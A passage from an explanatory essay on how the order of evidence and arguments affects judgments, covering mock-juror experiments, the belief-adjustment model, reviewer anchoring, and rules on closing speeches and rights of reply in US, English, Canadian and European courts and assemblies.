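|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
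| Exonerating | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

The participants who were most inclined to convict at the halfway point were the least inclined to convict at the end. Engel and colleagues say that these participants corrected for the one-sided evidence they had seen first. A perfect correction would have left all three groups equally inclined to convict, so these participants overcorrected.

Participants who did not have to state a leaning showed the same pattern. Their odds of convicting were about three times as high when the incriminating evidence came last as when it came first. The first experiment only compared presenting the incriminating evidence first with mixing the evidence. Presenting it first lowered the estimated chance of guilt by about 12 percentage points, but its direct effect on verdicts was not statistically significant.

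These effects are large enough to matter to a defendant, but order was far from the main influence on participants. In the second experiment, order and the halfway question together explained only about 4% of the variation in participants' estimates of guilt. By Bayes's rule, the evidence made Hans more than 99.9% likely to be guilty. Even the most suspicious group put the figure below 70%, so underrating the evidence affected participants' estimates more than order did.

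An early leaning also seems to persist somewhat. Among participants who saw the evidence in the same order, those who leaned towards guilt halfway through ended with estimates about 24 points higher than the rest. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* mentions another study in which student jurors' tentative verdicts affected their final ones. This doesn't prove that stating a view makes people stick to it, since someone who is strict halfway through will probably still be strict at the end. In Engel and colleagues' experiments, having to state a leaning made no significant difference to the final judgments.

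The strength of the last item also matters. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports studies in which people read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. They convicted more often when the last piece was strong. Another study, with a different trial and six pieces of evidence, again found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from order effects. Enescu and Kuhn varied the order of witnesses for judges, who convicted significantly less often when a defence eyewitness came last. The weight the judges said they gave each piece of evidence was unrelated to how much its position affected them. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that order influenced experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were swayed by what the client wanted.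 *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites a study in which doctors' diagnoses depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first.

### A model of how beliefs move

In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a *belief-adjustment model*, which can explain recency without forgetting. In this model, people adjust their current belief for each new item. The higher the belief already is, the less a favourable item raises it and the more an unfavourable item lowers it, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

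In a simple version, beliefs run from 0 to 1, and each item moves the belief by a fixed share of the room left in its direction:

- After a favourable item of strength *a*, the new belief is the old belief plus *a* × (1 − old belief).
- After an unfavourable item of strength *b*, the new belief is the old belief minus *b* × old belief.

The full model also allows some people to be more sensitive than others to good or bad news.

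Suppose a juror starts at 0.5 and hears one item on each side, both of strength 0.6:

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating, then exonerating | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Exonerating, then incriminating | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 |

A Bayesian juror would end at 0.5 in either order. Evidence that raises her belief from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of guilt by four, and equally strong evidence on the other side divides them by four. Hogarth and Einhorn's juror overshoots 0.5 because her belief can move further in response to the second item than it could in response to the first.

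In this version, the difference between the two orders is *a* × *b*, whatever the starting belief. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but with two items of strength 0.2 it would be only 0.04. Order should therefore matter most when both sides have strong evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a similar pattern, with larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in people's own ratings.

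If all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect. Two incriminating items, of strength 0.6 and 0.4, raise a belief in guilt from 0.5 to 0.88 in either order, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who update their view of a company's accounts as evidence comes in.

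Advocates in the model also have a reason to hold arguments back. Suppose the prosecutor has a further argument of strength 0.2. If he adds it to his opening, the juror's belief rises from 0.8 to 0.84, and the defence then lowers it to about 0.34. If he saves it for a rebuttal, the defence first lowers her belief to 0.32, and the extra argument then raises it to about 0.46. The argument adds less than 2 percentage points to her final belief if he uses it in the opening, but nearly 14 if he uses it in the rebuttal. In Li and Norman's model, by contrast, a sender gains nothing by saving information for a later turn.

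Hogarth and Einhorn predict that the first item can have more influence than later ones when people hear a few simple items and judge only at the end. The first item can become their starting point, and they adjust too little for the rest. In a long series, people may also tire and pay less attention to each new item. If tiredness halves the strength of the exonerating item in the table from 0.6 to 0.3, the juror ends at 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.56 instead of 0.32, so the side that spoke first wins. But if the evidence is complicated, people tend to update as they go along, even if nobody asks for their view until the end, and the model again predicts recency.

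This makes the model hard to apply to a real trial, which is long and complicated. The laboratory results are also mixed. According to Engel and colleagues, a 1998 experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson found a recency effect whenever mock jurors gave an estimate after every item. When jurors gave only a final estimate, the effect appeared only if they had also received background information. That fits the idea that judging step by step encourages recency. But Stone (1969) asked mock jurors for a tentative verdict after each side's case and found a clear primacy effect.

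### Reviewers who have already given a score

A rebuttal may have less effect on a listener who has already committed to a judgment. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, its authors reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores, but they seldom do. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites figures from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where fewer than 10% of reviews changed score after the 2016 rebuttals. At a 2018 language-processing conference, 13% of scores changed, which probably affected the acceptance of 6.6% of papers.

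One explanation is *anchoring*, in which people start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Another is that most replies are weak. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues needed a correction that clearly improved a paper. They also needed to know how reviewers would have scored the improved paper if those reviewers had seen it from the start.

They recruited 108 researchers, all with a PhD or studying for one, and asked each to review the same fake paper about detecting untrustworthy products online. Half saw an animated chart in which the authors' method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the rating rose only to 2.23. After they had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working chart and let them revise their scores. Because the fault was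 not the authors', reviewers had no reason to penalise them for it. The average scores were:

| | Frozen chart | After the correction | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Score for the paper's evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were not significantly lower than those of reviewers who had seen the working chart throughout, so the trial found no evidence of anchoring. More than half of the reviewers who saw the correction changed none of their scores, yet that group's final scores were close to the other group's. A low rate of changed scores is therefore weak evidence that reviewers ignore replies.

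The result is more convincing for the evidence score than for the overall score. Liu and colleagues estimate how often a randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group gives a higher overall score than one from the frozen-chart group, splitting ties evenly. This figure was 59% before the correction and 50% afterwards, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 40% to 61%, so the overall scores may have stayed as far apart as they began. For the evidence score, the figure fell from 64% to 49%, with an interval from 38% to 59%, so most of the original gap had probably closed.

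The trial also left out some of the things that make real reviewers stubborn. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may defend their first scores more firmly when other reviewers and the organisers can see those scores. The correction in the trial also came from an apparently neutral experimenter, whereas an author who replies to a bad review has a stake in the outcome, so a reviewer may reasonably discount the reply.

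### From the laboratory to a long trial

Engel and colleagues warn that the richer context of a real trial could cancel out order effects. Their participants spent about 45 minutes on the study and read short, written pieces of evidence without any advocate to interpret them. In court, each side usually retells its whole case in a closing argument, so the jury has heard from both sides recently even if one presented its evidence weeks before. But Engel and colleagues also think an emotional case might make order matter more.

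Their participants also decided alone. Deliberation may help if one juror reminds the others of early evidence. But jurors in the same trial all hear the evidence in the same order, so they tend to err in the same direction, and combining their votes won't remove those errors. Suppose three people judged Hans independently and decided by majority vote, each convicting at the rates in the table above. They would convict him 25% of the time if the incriminating evidence came first and 61% if it came last, a gap of 36 points compared with 25 for individuals.

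Telling people about recency doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, recency persisted even after experimenters trained people to understand the task. Kerstholt and Jackson's results suggest asking for a judgment only at the end, but jurors will form provisional views even if nobody asks.

Shorter, alternating turns look like a more promising way to reduce the order effect. If each side in the belief-adjustment example splits its case into two equal parts and the sides take turns, the juror ends at about 0.41 when the prosecution starts and 0.59 when the defence does, instead of 0.32 and 0.68. This cuts the order effect by half, although the last speaker keeps some advantage. In Engel and colleagues' second experiment, mixing the two sides' evidence also produced verdicts between those from the two orders that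 kept each side's evidence together.

An early opening statement may help the side that speaks later. Engel and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Wells, Wrightsman and others in which the defence won more acquittals if it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. A written record could also help, because it lets a judge reread the evidence she heard first. Engel and colleagues' participants had no written record, so the results may overstate how much order affects a judge who works from a full case file.

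## Who has the last word in a criminal trial, and why?

When the evidence in a jury trial is complete, each side makes a closing speech. The lawyers can't introduce new evidence at this stage, but they can tell the jury what to make of the evidence it has heard. The courts in this table all put the burden of proving guilt on the prosecution, yet they differ on who speaks last:

| Court | Order of closing speeches |
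|---|---|
| US federal courts | Prosecution, defence, prosecution |
| Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Pennsylvania | Defence, prosecution |
| England and Wales | Prosecution, defence |
| Canada, if the defence called no witnesses | Prosecution, defence |
| Canada, if the defence called witnesses | Defence, prosecution |

Under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the government argues first, the defence argues next and the government then rebuts (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument*, 2015). The committee that drafted the rule in 1974 wanted all federal courts to follow the same practice. The prosecutor speaks twice and has the last word, but the defence hears an argument before answering it. In Massachusetts and the three other states that the Boston Bar Association lists in its defence of the Massachusetts order, the prosecutor speaks only once,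 after the defence has finished.

A federal defendant loses much of the benefit of hearing the prosecutor first if the prosecutor saves his best argument for the rebuttal. Under Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, an argument moves the jury more after the defence has spoken, so the prosecutor has good reason to wait. In *United States v. Smith* (2020), a trial judge let the government skip its first speech and still make a rebuttal. The Fourth Circuit held that this broke Rule 29.1 because it made it harder for the defendant to answer the government's arguments, but it upheld the conviction. In another federal case, published by FindLaw, the trial judge ordered a new trial because the government raised an argument in its rebuttal that it had left out of its first speech.

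Some states let the defence prevent a rebuttal by giving up its own closing speech. A rule published by the Tennessee Courts allows the defendant to waive all remaining argument after the state's first speech. Florida's *Rule 3.381. Final Arguments* allows the prosecutor no rebuttal if the defence makes no closing speech. A defence lawyer can use these rules if he thinks the rebuttal would hurt his case more than his own speech would help it.

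In England and Wales, Parliament gave the defence the last word with the *Criminal Procedure (Right of Reply) Act 1964*. Before then, the prosecution could use its right of reply after the defence's closing speech. The Act moved the reply to between the end of the defence evidence and that speech, so the prosecution can still comment on the defence's witnesses, but not on what the defence lawyer says about them in closing. The Act also ended the right of the Attorney General and the Solicitor General, the government's senior lawyers, to reply simply because they were appearing for the Crown in person.

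The record of the UK Parliament (1964) shows no debate in the House of Lords when the bill passed its third reading. But the change was large by historical standards. Mitchell (2000) notes in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* that English defence lawyers couldn't make speeches to the jury at all until 1836.

### *R. v. Rose*

In Canada, the defence partly controls the order. Under section 651 of Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), the accused speaks last if the defence examined no witnesses. Otherwise the prosecution, known as the Crown, speaks last. This was still the law in April 2026, despite constitutional challenges. In *R. v. R.H.*, a 1995 case from the Nova Scotia Courts, the trial judge struck the rule down as a breach of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution. The Crown appealed and won. Three years later, the Supreme Court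 of Canada's *R. v. Rose (J.)* (1998) settled the question for the whole country.

The Crown had charged Jeffrey Rose with murdering his mother, who died by strangulation. Martin, in *Interrogating the prosecution process*, describes the evidence as close. Rose said his mother had killed herself. She had a history of severe mental illness and suicide attempts, though she had seemed in good spirits in the weeks before her death. He admitted hitting her and then going out. He said he came back to find her strangled with a coaxial cable, then panicked and disposed of her body. The pathologists on both sides agreed that her injuries were equally consistent with suicide and murder.

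The last defence witness was one of these pathologists, Frederick Jaffe. When the Crown questioned him, he said that this kind of strangulation turns the face blue until someone removes the cord, and that a reasonably skilled observer would notice. Nobody had asked Rose or the Crown's own pathologist about this. The defence asked Jaffe no more questions about it and did not mention it in its closing speech.

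The Crown, speaking last, made Rose's failure to mention a blue face an important part of its case. It argued that he hadn't seen one and that there hadn't been one, so he could hardly have found his mother as he described. The defence had an obvious answer, that nobody had asked Rose what colour her face was, but it had already spoken. It asked the judge either to let it reply or to address the point in his instructions to the jury. The judge refused both requests, and the jury convicted Rose of second-degree murder.

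On appeal, Rose argued that the order of speeches had denied him his right to "make full answer and defence", because he couldn't answer an argument he hadn't heard. He also argued that the *Criminal Code* unfairly made him choose between this right and his right to call witnesses. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four.

Four judges supported the main majority opinion, which held that an accused person has to answer the evidence and the Crown's theory of the case, rather than the Crown's closing speech. He knows the evidence and that theory before the closing speeches begin. In the majority's view, Rose's lawyer should have seen from the questions to Jaffe that the Crown thought the blue face mattered, and leaving it out was a tactical decision rather than an unfairness imposed by the law.

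Because Rose's lawyer spoke first, he had to guess which points the Crown would use. He could have pointed out that nobody had asked his client about the colour, but if the Crown was going to ignore that point, answering it might only have drawn the jury's attention to it. If he had heard the Crown's speech first, he would have known that the blue face needed an answer.

Justice Binnie, writing for the four dissenters, thought that the majority had separated evidence from speeches too sharply. He argued that advocates shape evidence into a story, and that skilled ones can make the same facts leave very different impressions. A lawyer therefore often needs to answer the other side's "spin" as much as the facts behind it. The dissent cites the scene in *Julius Caesar* where Brutus explains the assassination to the crowd and Antony, speaking after him, turns it against the killers.

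Binnie also pointed out that most common-law jurisdictions either let the defence choose to speak last or have three speeches, as in US federal courts. With three speeches, the prosecution speaks first and last, so Rose's lawyer could have answered the point about the blue face if the Crown had made it in its first speech. Under section 651, the Crown heard the defence's speech before making its own and knew that nobody could reply.

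### What the judges made of the psychology

The majority also doubted that speaking last helps. It cited three psychological studies from the 1960s and a 1978 book on social psychology in court, and remarked that many experienced defence lawyers prefer to speak first, while the evidence is fresh in the jury's mind. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, went further and concluded from the research and the lawyers' preferences that speaking last gives the Crown no inherent advantage. The dissent cited none of these four works and relied instead on legal writing, reports by law reform bodies and an inquiry into the wrongful conviction of Guy Paul Morin in Canada.

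Martin accuses the majority of "cherry picking" from old research. Her better objection is that the studies tested which of two speeches is more persuasive, whereas Rose complained that the Crown had put a new interpretation on the evidence when nobody could answer it. Swapping the order of two fixed speeches can't test Rose's complaint, because in a real trial the order affects what each side chooses to say. Insko's experiment is more relevant because the second speaker did better when only he answered the other side, which is close to what happened to Rose.

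The lawyers' preferences don't do much to support the majority's view either. If some defence lawyers would rather speak first and others last, the obvious solution is to let them choose. The majority accepted that this could improve on the existing law, as could an earlier proposal by Canada's Law Reform Commission, but held that the constitution didn't require it.

### A limited right to reply

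The majority did offer some protection against an unfair final speech. If a lawyer says something improper or seriously inaccurate, the judge should normally correct it when instructing the jury. If that isn't enough, the judge may let the other side make a limited reply, but only in "the clearest cases of unfairness". For example, the Crown's closing speech might change its legal theory so dramatically that the accused couldn't have been expected to answer it, or the Crown might have misled the accused about the theory it would use. If the judge fails to repair the harm, an appeal court can order a new trial.

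This would not have helped Rose. The Crown's theory throughout was that he had strangled his mother, and only its use of one piece of evidence came as a surprise. A right of reply can restrain the first speaker even if nobody uses it, as in Wu's trial, but only if he expects it to apply to what he is planning. The Canadian version should discourage prosecutors from switching theories at the last moment, but it does little to deter them from saving an awkward detail for a speech that nobody can answer.

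### Should the side with the burden of proof speak last?

The usual argument for giving the prosecutor the last word is that the side that has to persuade the jury should get the last chance to do it. The prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence can win without proving anything. The Boston Bar Association gives this as the first of its two reasons for keeping the Massachusetts order. Mitchell quotes a 1958 article by Marilyn Kunkel and Gilbert Geis that presents the last word as a way to balance the heavy burden on the state.

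Mitchell, a former criminal defence lawyer, thinks this reasoning makes sense in a civil dispute but not in a criminal trial. The prosecution's burden is deliberately heavy because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Compensating the prosecution for that burden would partly defeat its purpose. Supporters of the rule also have to concede that the last word is a real advantage, since otherwise it could not offset the burden.

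Suppose a juror should convict only if she is at least 95% sure of guilt, which means odds of 19 to 1. If the prosecution speaks last and its rebuttal makes the odds look twice as high as the evidence justifies, she will convict when the evidence supports odds of only 9.5 to 1, or about 90.5%. If the defence speaks last and makes the odds look half as high as they should, she will convict only when the evidence supports odds of at least 38 to 1, or 97.4%. Giving the defence the last word therefore lets more guilty people go but exposes fewer innocent people to conviction, which is the better risk on Mitchell's view of what criminal trials are for.

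A supporter could reply that the rebuttal only corrects distortions in the defence's speech. That may be true in some trials, but a defence lawyer who spoke last could correct the prosecutor's distortions just as well. American courts have mostly replied instead that the constitution doesn't entitle the two sides to equal treatment. A Californian appeal court argued in 1984 that the unequal burden of proof shows that due process doesn't require exactly equal procedural rights. This answers a defendant's claim to a constitutional right to the last word, but it doesn't show that giving the prosecutor the last word is good policy.

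Kunkel and Geis also report an argument about misconduct. A defendant can appeal against a conviction if the prosecutor says something improper in his rebuttal, but the prosecution has no remedy if the defence does the same in the final speech. Speaking last at least lets the prosecutor limit the damage. This argument is stronger than the one about balance because it doesn't depend on making convictions easier. But it justifies a reply only when the defence has misbehaved, and the judge can often deal with that by correcting the record, as the majority in *Rose* expected judges to do. An appeal is also a poor remedy for a defendant who may spend years in prison before winning it.

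Mitchell adds that the prosecution has practical advantages that don't appear in the formal rules. It can use the police and state laboratories, and by one estimate he cites, prosecutors' budgets are about three times those of public defenders. He also reports that European commentators consider the American order unfair. He gives their view less weight because he thinks European courts come close to presuming guilt once investigators have completed their file, which makes a final defence speech more important there.

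The burden of proof doesn't explain the differences between countries very well. English prosecutors carry it too, yet the defence speaks last. The Nova Scotia judge who struck down section 651(3) even used the burden to justify having the Crown speak first and the accused answer. That reading is at least as natural, since an accused person can't sensibly answer a case before the prosecution has made it. The idea that the side with the burden should speak last fits better with the California hearings where a jury chooses the penalty, since neither side has a burden of proof there and the defence speaks last.

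In November 2020, a member of the public sent Mitchell's article to the US federal judiciary and proposed deleting the government's rebuttal from Rule 29.1. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2021) put the suggestion on its May 2021 agenda.

### Trading evidence for the last word

The burden of proof can't explain the Canadian rule, because the Crown has to prove guilt whether or not the defence calls witnesses. In *R. v. R.H.*, the Crown argued that the rule balances the two sides' interests in a fair trial. A more specific reason would be that the Crown should be able to comment to the jury on new defence evidence, but it doesn't need the last word to do that. An English prosecutor can comment on the defence's witnesses and still speak before the defence.

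Tying the last word to silence gives defence lawyers a reason to hold back useful evidence. Suppose a lawyer expects these chances of acquittal:

| | Defence speaks first | Defence speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| No defence witness | 40% | 48% |
| Defence witness | 45% | 53% |

The witness adds five percentage points to the chance of acquittal, and the last word adds eight. If the order of speeches were fixed, the lawyer would call the witness either way. Under the Canadian rule, he has to choose between a 45% chance with the witness and a 48% chance without, so he leaves the witness out. The jury decides the case without hearing evidence that both the jurors and the accused would have wanted presented.

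The rule works like the publication cost in Kartik and colleagues' model. It can keep out evidence that is worth less to the accused than the final speech, though not a decisive alibi, which is worth more. It also makes the accused's silence harder to interpret than the car seller's. A Canadian accused who calls nobody may have no helpful witness, or he may have one whose testimony is worth less to him than the last word. Jurors who don't know about the rule may think his case is weaker than it is.

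Rose's trial shows a second disadvantage of calling a witness. Jaffe helped the defence by agreeing that suicide was possible, but calling him let the Crown question him about the blue face and then speak last about his answer. A defence lawyer who can get a helpful fact by cross-examining a Crown witness has good reason to do that instead, since he loses the final speech only if witnesses are examined for the accused.

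An accused can also lose the last word because of a co-accused. Under section 651(4), if either of two people tried together examines a witness, both have to speak before the Crown does. Suppose the first accused has a witness who helps only the first accused's case, and the second calls nobody. The second still loses the final speech. If he values it enough, he will want the first not to call the witness, even though the testimony may help the jury reach the right verdict about the first.

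Judges sometimes depart from the rule that the defence speaks last if it calls no evidence. In *R. v. Shergill (S.)*, a 1997 case in the Ontario Court (General Division), the accused asked to make his opening statement immediately after the Crown's, and his lawyer promised to call evidence that a Crown witness was the real murderer. The judge agreed because the case was exceptional, but ruled that the Crown would speak last even if the defence called no evidence. Otherwise the defence could have told the jury about its evidence at the start, never produced it, and still had the final speech.

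Florida used to have a similar rule with one important difference. Mitchell quotes a 1972 decision that gave the defendant the concluding argument if he offered no testimony except his own. He could therefore testify and keep the last word, but he would lose it if he called another witness to confirm his account. Discouraging him from calling other witnesses seems particularly bad, because a jury has more reason to doubt his testimony than an independent witness's.

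In *Taking the "Sandwich" Off of the Menu*, Velasco (2004) asked whether Florida should abandon a procedure more than 150 years old and let prosecutors have the last word. Florida has since done so. Under the current Rule 3.381, the prosecutor opens and closes the argument in every criminal trial, except at the sentencing stage of a capital case. This removes the reason to withhold witnesses by taking the last word from every defendant. Giving every defendant the last word, as Minnesota once did, would have had the same benefit. Mitchell describes Minnesota as the only state where the defendant always spoke last, until an amendment gave the prosecution a rebuttal there too.

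Comparing verdicts before and after such changes would be more useful than the psychological studies that the majority cited in *Rose*. Florida's figures would still be hard to interpret, because defendants there lost both the last word and a reason not to call witnesses. Even if both effects were large, they could offset each other and leave the acquittal rate unchanged. The comparison would be clearer if it covered only trials in which the defence would have called witnesses under either rule. Martin thinks that judges who doubt whether a right of reply matters should either "test it" or decide from first principles.

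## When do courts and assemblies guarantee a right of reply?

A right to reply is different from a right to speak last. In a US federal trial, the defence can answer the prosecutor's first closing speech, but the prosecutor still speaks last. Courts and assemblies that guarantee replies also need a way to end them, because an argument could continue indefinitely if everyone could answer every speech.

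### Answering an adviser who takes no side

In several European supreme courts, an independent law officer advises the judges on how to decide a case. He traditionally speaks after both parties have finished. If he takes neither side, it isn't obvious that the parties should be able to answer him.

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Borgers v. Belgium* (1991). André Borgers, a lawyer convicted of forgery, appealed twice to Belgium's Court of Cassation, which reviews only points of law. The first time, the court's law officer, the *avocat général*, supported his appeal and he won. The second time, the same officer recommended dismissing the appeal, and the judges did so. Borgers hadn't seen the recommendation in advance, and Belgian law barred him from submitting even a written note afterwards. The officer then joined the judges' private deliberations, though he had no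 vote.

Borgers complained that he could neither reply nor speak last, and that the officer was present at the deliberations. The European Court of Human Rights found by 18 votes to 4 that the hearing had been unfair. The majority accepted that the officer was objective, but held that by recommending dismissal he had become, "objectively speaking", Borgers's opponent, and that Borgers had a clear interest in commenting before the argument closed. The majority gave even more weight to the officer's presence at the deliberations, where he had another chance to press his view without Borgers being able to contradict him.

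The same court had unanimously approved essentially the same Belgian procedure in the *Delcourt* case in 1970. The majority now pointed to the growing importance of appearances and the public's greater sensitivity to fairness. Judge Cremona, dissenting, replied that it made no sense to treat the same officer as Borgers's ally in one appeal and his enemy in the next.

Judge Martens, also dissenting, imagined a court where one of five judges prepares each case and states his opinion in public before the judges deliberate. That judge would naturally speak after the parties, and Martens thought nobody would call it unfair if the parties couldn't answer him. He thought the Belgian officer was in much the same position. Judge Storme warned that if the officer disclosed his opinion in advance, he would end up debating with the accused and really become his opponent.

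Martens's comparison is a good argument against treating the officer as an enemy, but parties still need a right of reply. An impartial officer can misread a document or overlook a precedent, and the party who stands to lose is likely to notice. With an impartial adviser, the right of reply serves mainly to correct mistakes, whereas in Wu's trial it restrained a prosecutor who wanted to win.

The Strasbourg court later put less weight on the idea of the officer as an opponent. In *Vermeulen*, a Belgian civil case from 1996, the majority no longer described the officer that way, as noted in a dissent published by the legal database Lexploria. The majority relied instead on the parties' right to know and comment on everything submitted to influence the court, even by an independent officer.

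### Kress and the written reply

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kress v. France* (2001) shows how a court can protect the right of reply without letting a party speak last at the hearing. In France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, the Government Commissioner spoke after the parties' lawyers. He was a member of the court who gave his own opinion and, despite his title, did not represent the government.

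According to the text of the judgment on lagen.nu, the parties had three safeguards:

- Before the hearing, their lawyers could ask the Commissioner for the general direction of his submissions.
- After the hearing, they could answer him in a written "memorandum for the deliberations", which a judge read out to the others before they discussed the case.
- If the Commissioner raised a legal ground that neither party had relied on, the presiding judge would adjourn the case so that they could argue about it.

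Mrs Kress objected that a memorandum did not let her restate all her arguments and was not part of the case file. Her lawyer had nevertheless used one, and the judges found unanimously that the three safeguards were enough. But they found the Commissioner's presence at the deliberations unfair, with seven judges dissenting in part.

The judgment also distinguishes *equality of arms* from the right to comment. Equality of arms means that neither party should be at a substantial disadvantage to the other. The Commissioner's surprise submissions did not violate it, because both parties heard them for the first time at the hearing. The right to comment has to be a separate requirement because two parties can be equally unable to answer an important point.

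A right of reply is also of little use to someone who doesn't know what he has to answer. In a later French case described by Lexploria, a man without a lawyer couldn't find out the general direction of the Commissioner's submissions, so he couldn't prepare a memorandum. The Strasbourg judges found a violation. But in *APBP v. France* (2002), according to another Lexploria summary, they rejected a complaint from a party that had not used the memorandum, because doubts about whether it would work didn't excuse the failure to try it.

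### Why the EU court refused a reply

An Advocate General at the European Court of Justice gives a public opinion on how the judges should decide a case. Ten days after hearing the opinion in *Emesa Sugar (Free Zone) NV v Aruba* (2000), the company Emesa Sugar asked to submit written comments on it, but the judges refused.

They reasoned that an Advocate General has the same status and independence as a judge and defends nobody's interests. His opinion ends the argument between the parties and opens the court's deliberation. This role resembles that of Martens's imaginary judge, although the EU's Advocates General do not attend the judges' private deliberations.

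The EU judges also worried that if Emesa could comment, the other parties would need a chance to answer its comments. In a case referred by a national court, as this one was, those parties would include every member state, the European Commission and the other EU institutions. The judges thought that these replies would make cases considerably longer, partly because of the court's rules on the use of languages.

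The judges kept one exception, which lets them reopen the hearing if they lack information or if the case depends on an argument the parties have not debated. Agence Europe's *Parties to a trial may not respond to the conclusions* reports that they had already done so in several cases since 1996. Emesa had neither asked for the hearing to be reopened nor identified anything specific that would justify it.

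In *Kress*, the French government also argued that the Commissioner was really a judge. The Strasbourg court was unconvinced, partly because he had no vote. Both the French and EU procedures give the parties a chance to discuss a new argument, but they differ when an officer mishandles one that has already been raised. A French litigant could respond in a memorandum, while an EU litigant must rely on the judges to notice the mistake or agree to reopen the hearing.

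Courts still differ on whether parties may reply to the legal officer who advises the judges. Belgium's Court of Cassation began to allow replies immediately after *Borgers*, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution ResDH (2001)108* (2001), and Lexploria records that the court's officer stopped attending the deliberations. France renamed its Commissioner the "public rapporteur" in 2009 and now lets the parties' lawyers speak briefly after him. The EU court still gives parties no general right to answer an Advocate General. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a Dutch fishing organisation's complaint about this, noting that the organisation could ask the EU judges to reopen the hearing.

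### Saving an argument for the last brief

In written appeals, courts often control what a party may put in its reply. Under the US Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, the appellant files an opening brief, the other side responds, and the appellant may then file a reply. Any further brief requires the court's permission. The appellant therefore gets two turns and the last word in writing, although the other side may still be able to answer at an oral hearing.

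This gives the appellant a reason to save its best argument for the reply. To prevent this, US appeal courts generally refuse to consider arguments first raised in the reply. A judge can also make an exception and let the other side file a further response, often called a *sur-reply*.

Suppose an appellant has a 20% chance of winning without its best argument, 40% if it makes the argument and the other side answers it, and 60% if nobody answers it. If there is no oral hearing, its chances are:

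| Court's approach | Argument in the opening brief | Argument saved for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts new arguments in a reply | 40% | 60% |
| Ignores new arguments in a reply | 40% | 20% |
| Allows a further response | 40% | 40% |

If a court ignores late arguments, the appellant has a clear reason to open with its best one. Allowing the other side a further response only removes the advantage of waiting, but it lets the court consider an argument that might be correct. It therefore makes sense for courts to ignore late arguments as a rule and allow further responses as an exception. The Fourth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Smith* protects defendants from a similar tactic in closing speeches.

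The appellant must still be free to answer whatever the other side has raised, even with points that were not in its opening brief. Otherwise it would have to predict every possible objection in that brief, making the brief longer and the reply almost useless. Cases are difficult when a party presents a new argument as an answer to an old one.

If both sides appeal, the federal rules allow a fourth brief, in which the side that appealed second may reply only on the issues in its own appeal. Each side can therefore file the last brief on the rulings it challenges.

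### Limiting the number of replies

Assemblies mostly limit how often people may reply. In the UK House of Commons, a member can normally speak only once on the same question. A member who moves a *substantive motion*, a self-contained proposal for the House to decide, may speak again in reply, but the mover of an amendment may not. Members who have already spoken can't make another speech to answer the reply, though they can interrupt if the mover gives way.

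Countries accuse each other in speeches to the UN General Assembly, and its rules let the president grant a reply if a speech given after the list of speakers has closed makes one desirable. Under guidelines the Assembly adopted in 1979, each delegation gets at most two replies per item at a meeting, the first of up to ten minutes and the second of up to five. When two meetings on the same day cover the same item, delegations should wait until the end of the day to reply.

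If country A criticises country B in the General Assembly, B can reply, A can answer, and each can speak once more. After that the exchange stops, even if A has just made a new accusation. A limit on the number of replies is easier to apply than a ban on new arguments, because the president doesn't have to decide what counts as new, but it is less effective at stopping a speaker from saving an argument for the end. That weakness probably matters less in the General Assembly than in court, since B can return to the subject at another meeting.

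### Debate before every vote

Assemblies also have to decide when members may debate. Hafer and Landa (2015), in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, compare an assembly that debates only once, before a series of votes, with one that can reopen the debate before each vote. In their model, an argument persuades some voters and turns others against the speaker's position, so a speaker may prefer to say nothing.

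In their example, a legislature chooses a tax rate of 18%, 25% or 38%. It first votes between 18% and 38%, then between the winner and 25%. Rich wants the lowest rate and Libby the highest. Currently, a majority prefers 38% to 18%, but 25% would beat either. One argument remains, about how a higher rate would affect firms hostile to trade unions, and nobody knows how the voters will react to it. If they hear it before the first vote, they will choose either 18% or 38%.

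| When the voters hear the argument | If it moves them towards a higher tax | If it moves them towards a lower tax |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | 25% |
| Before the second vote | 38% | 25% |
| Before the first vote | 38% | 18% |

If the only debate takes place before the first vote, Rich and Libby both stay silent because each would rather have 25% for certain than gamble on the two extremes.

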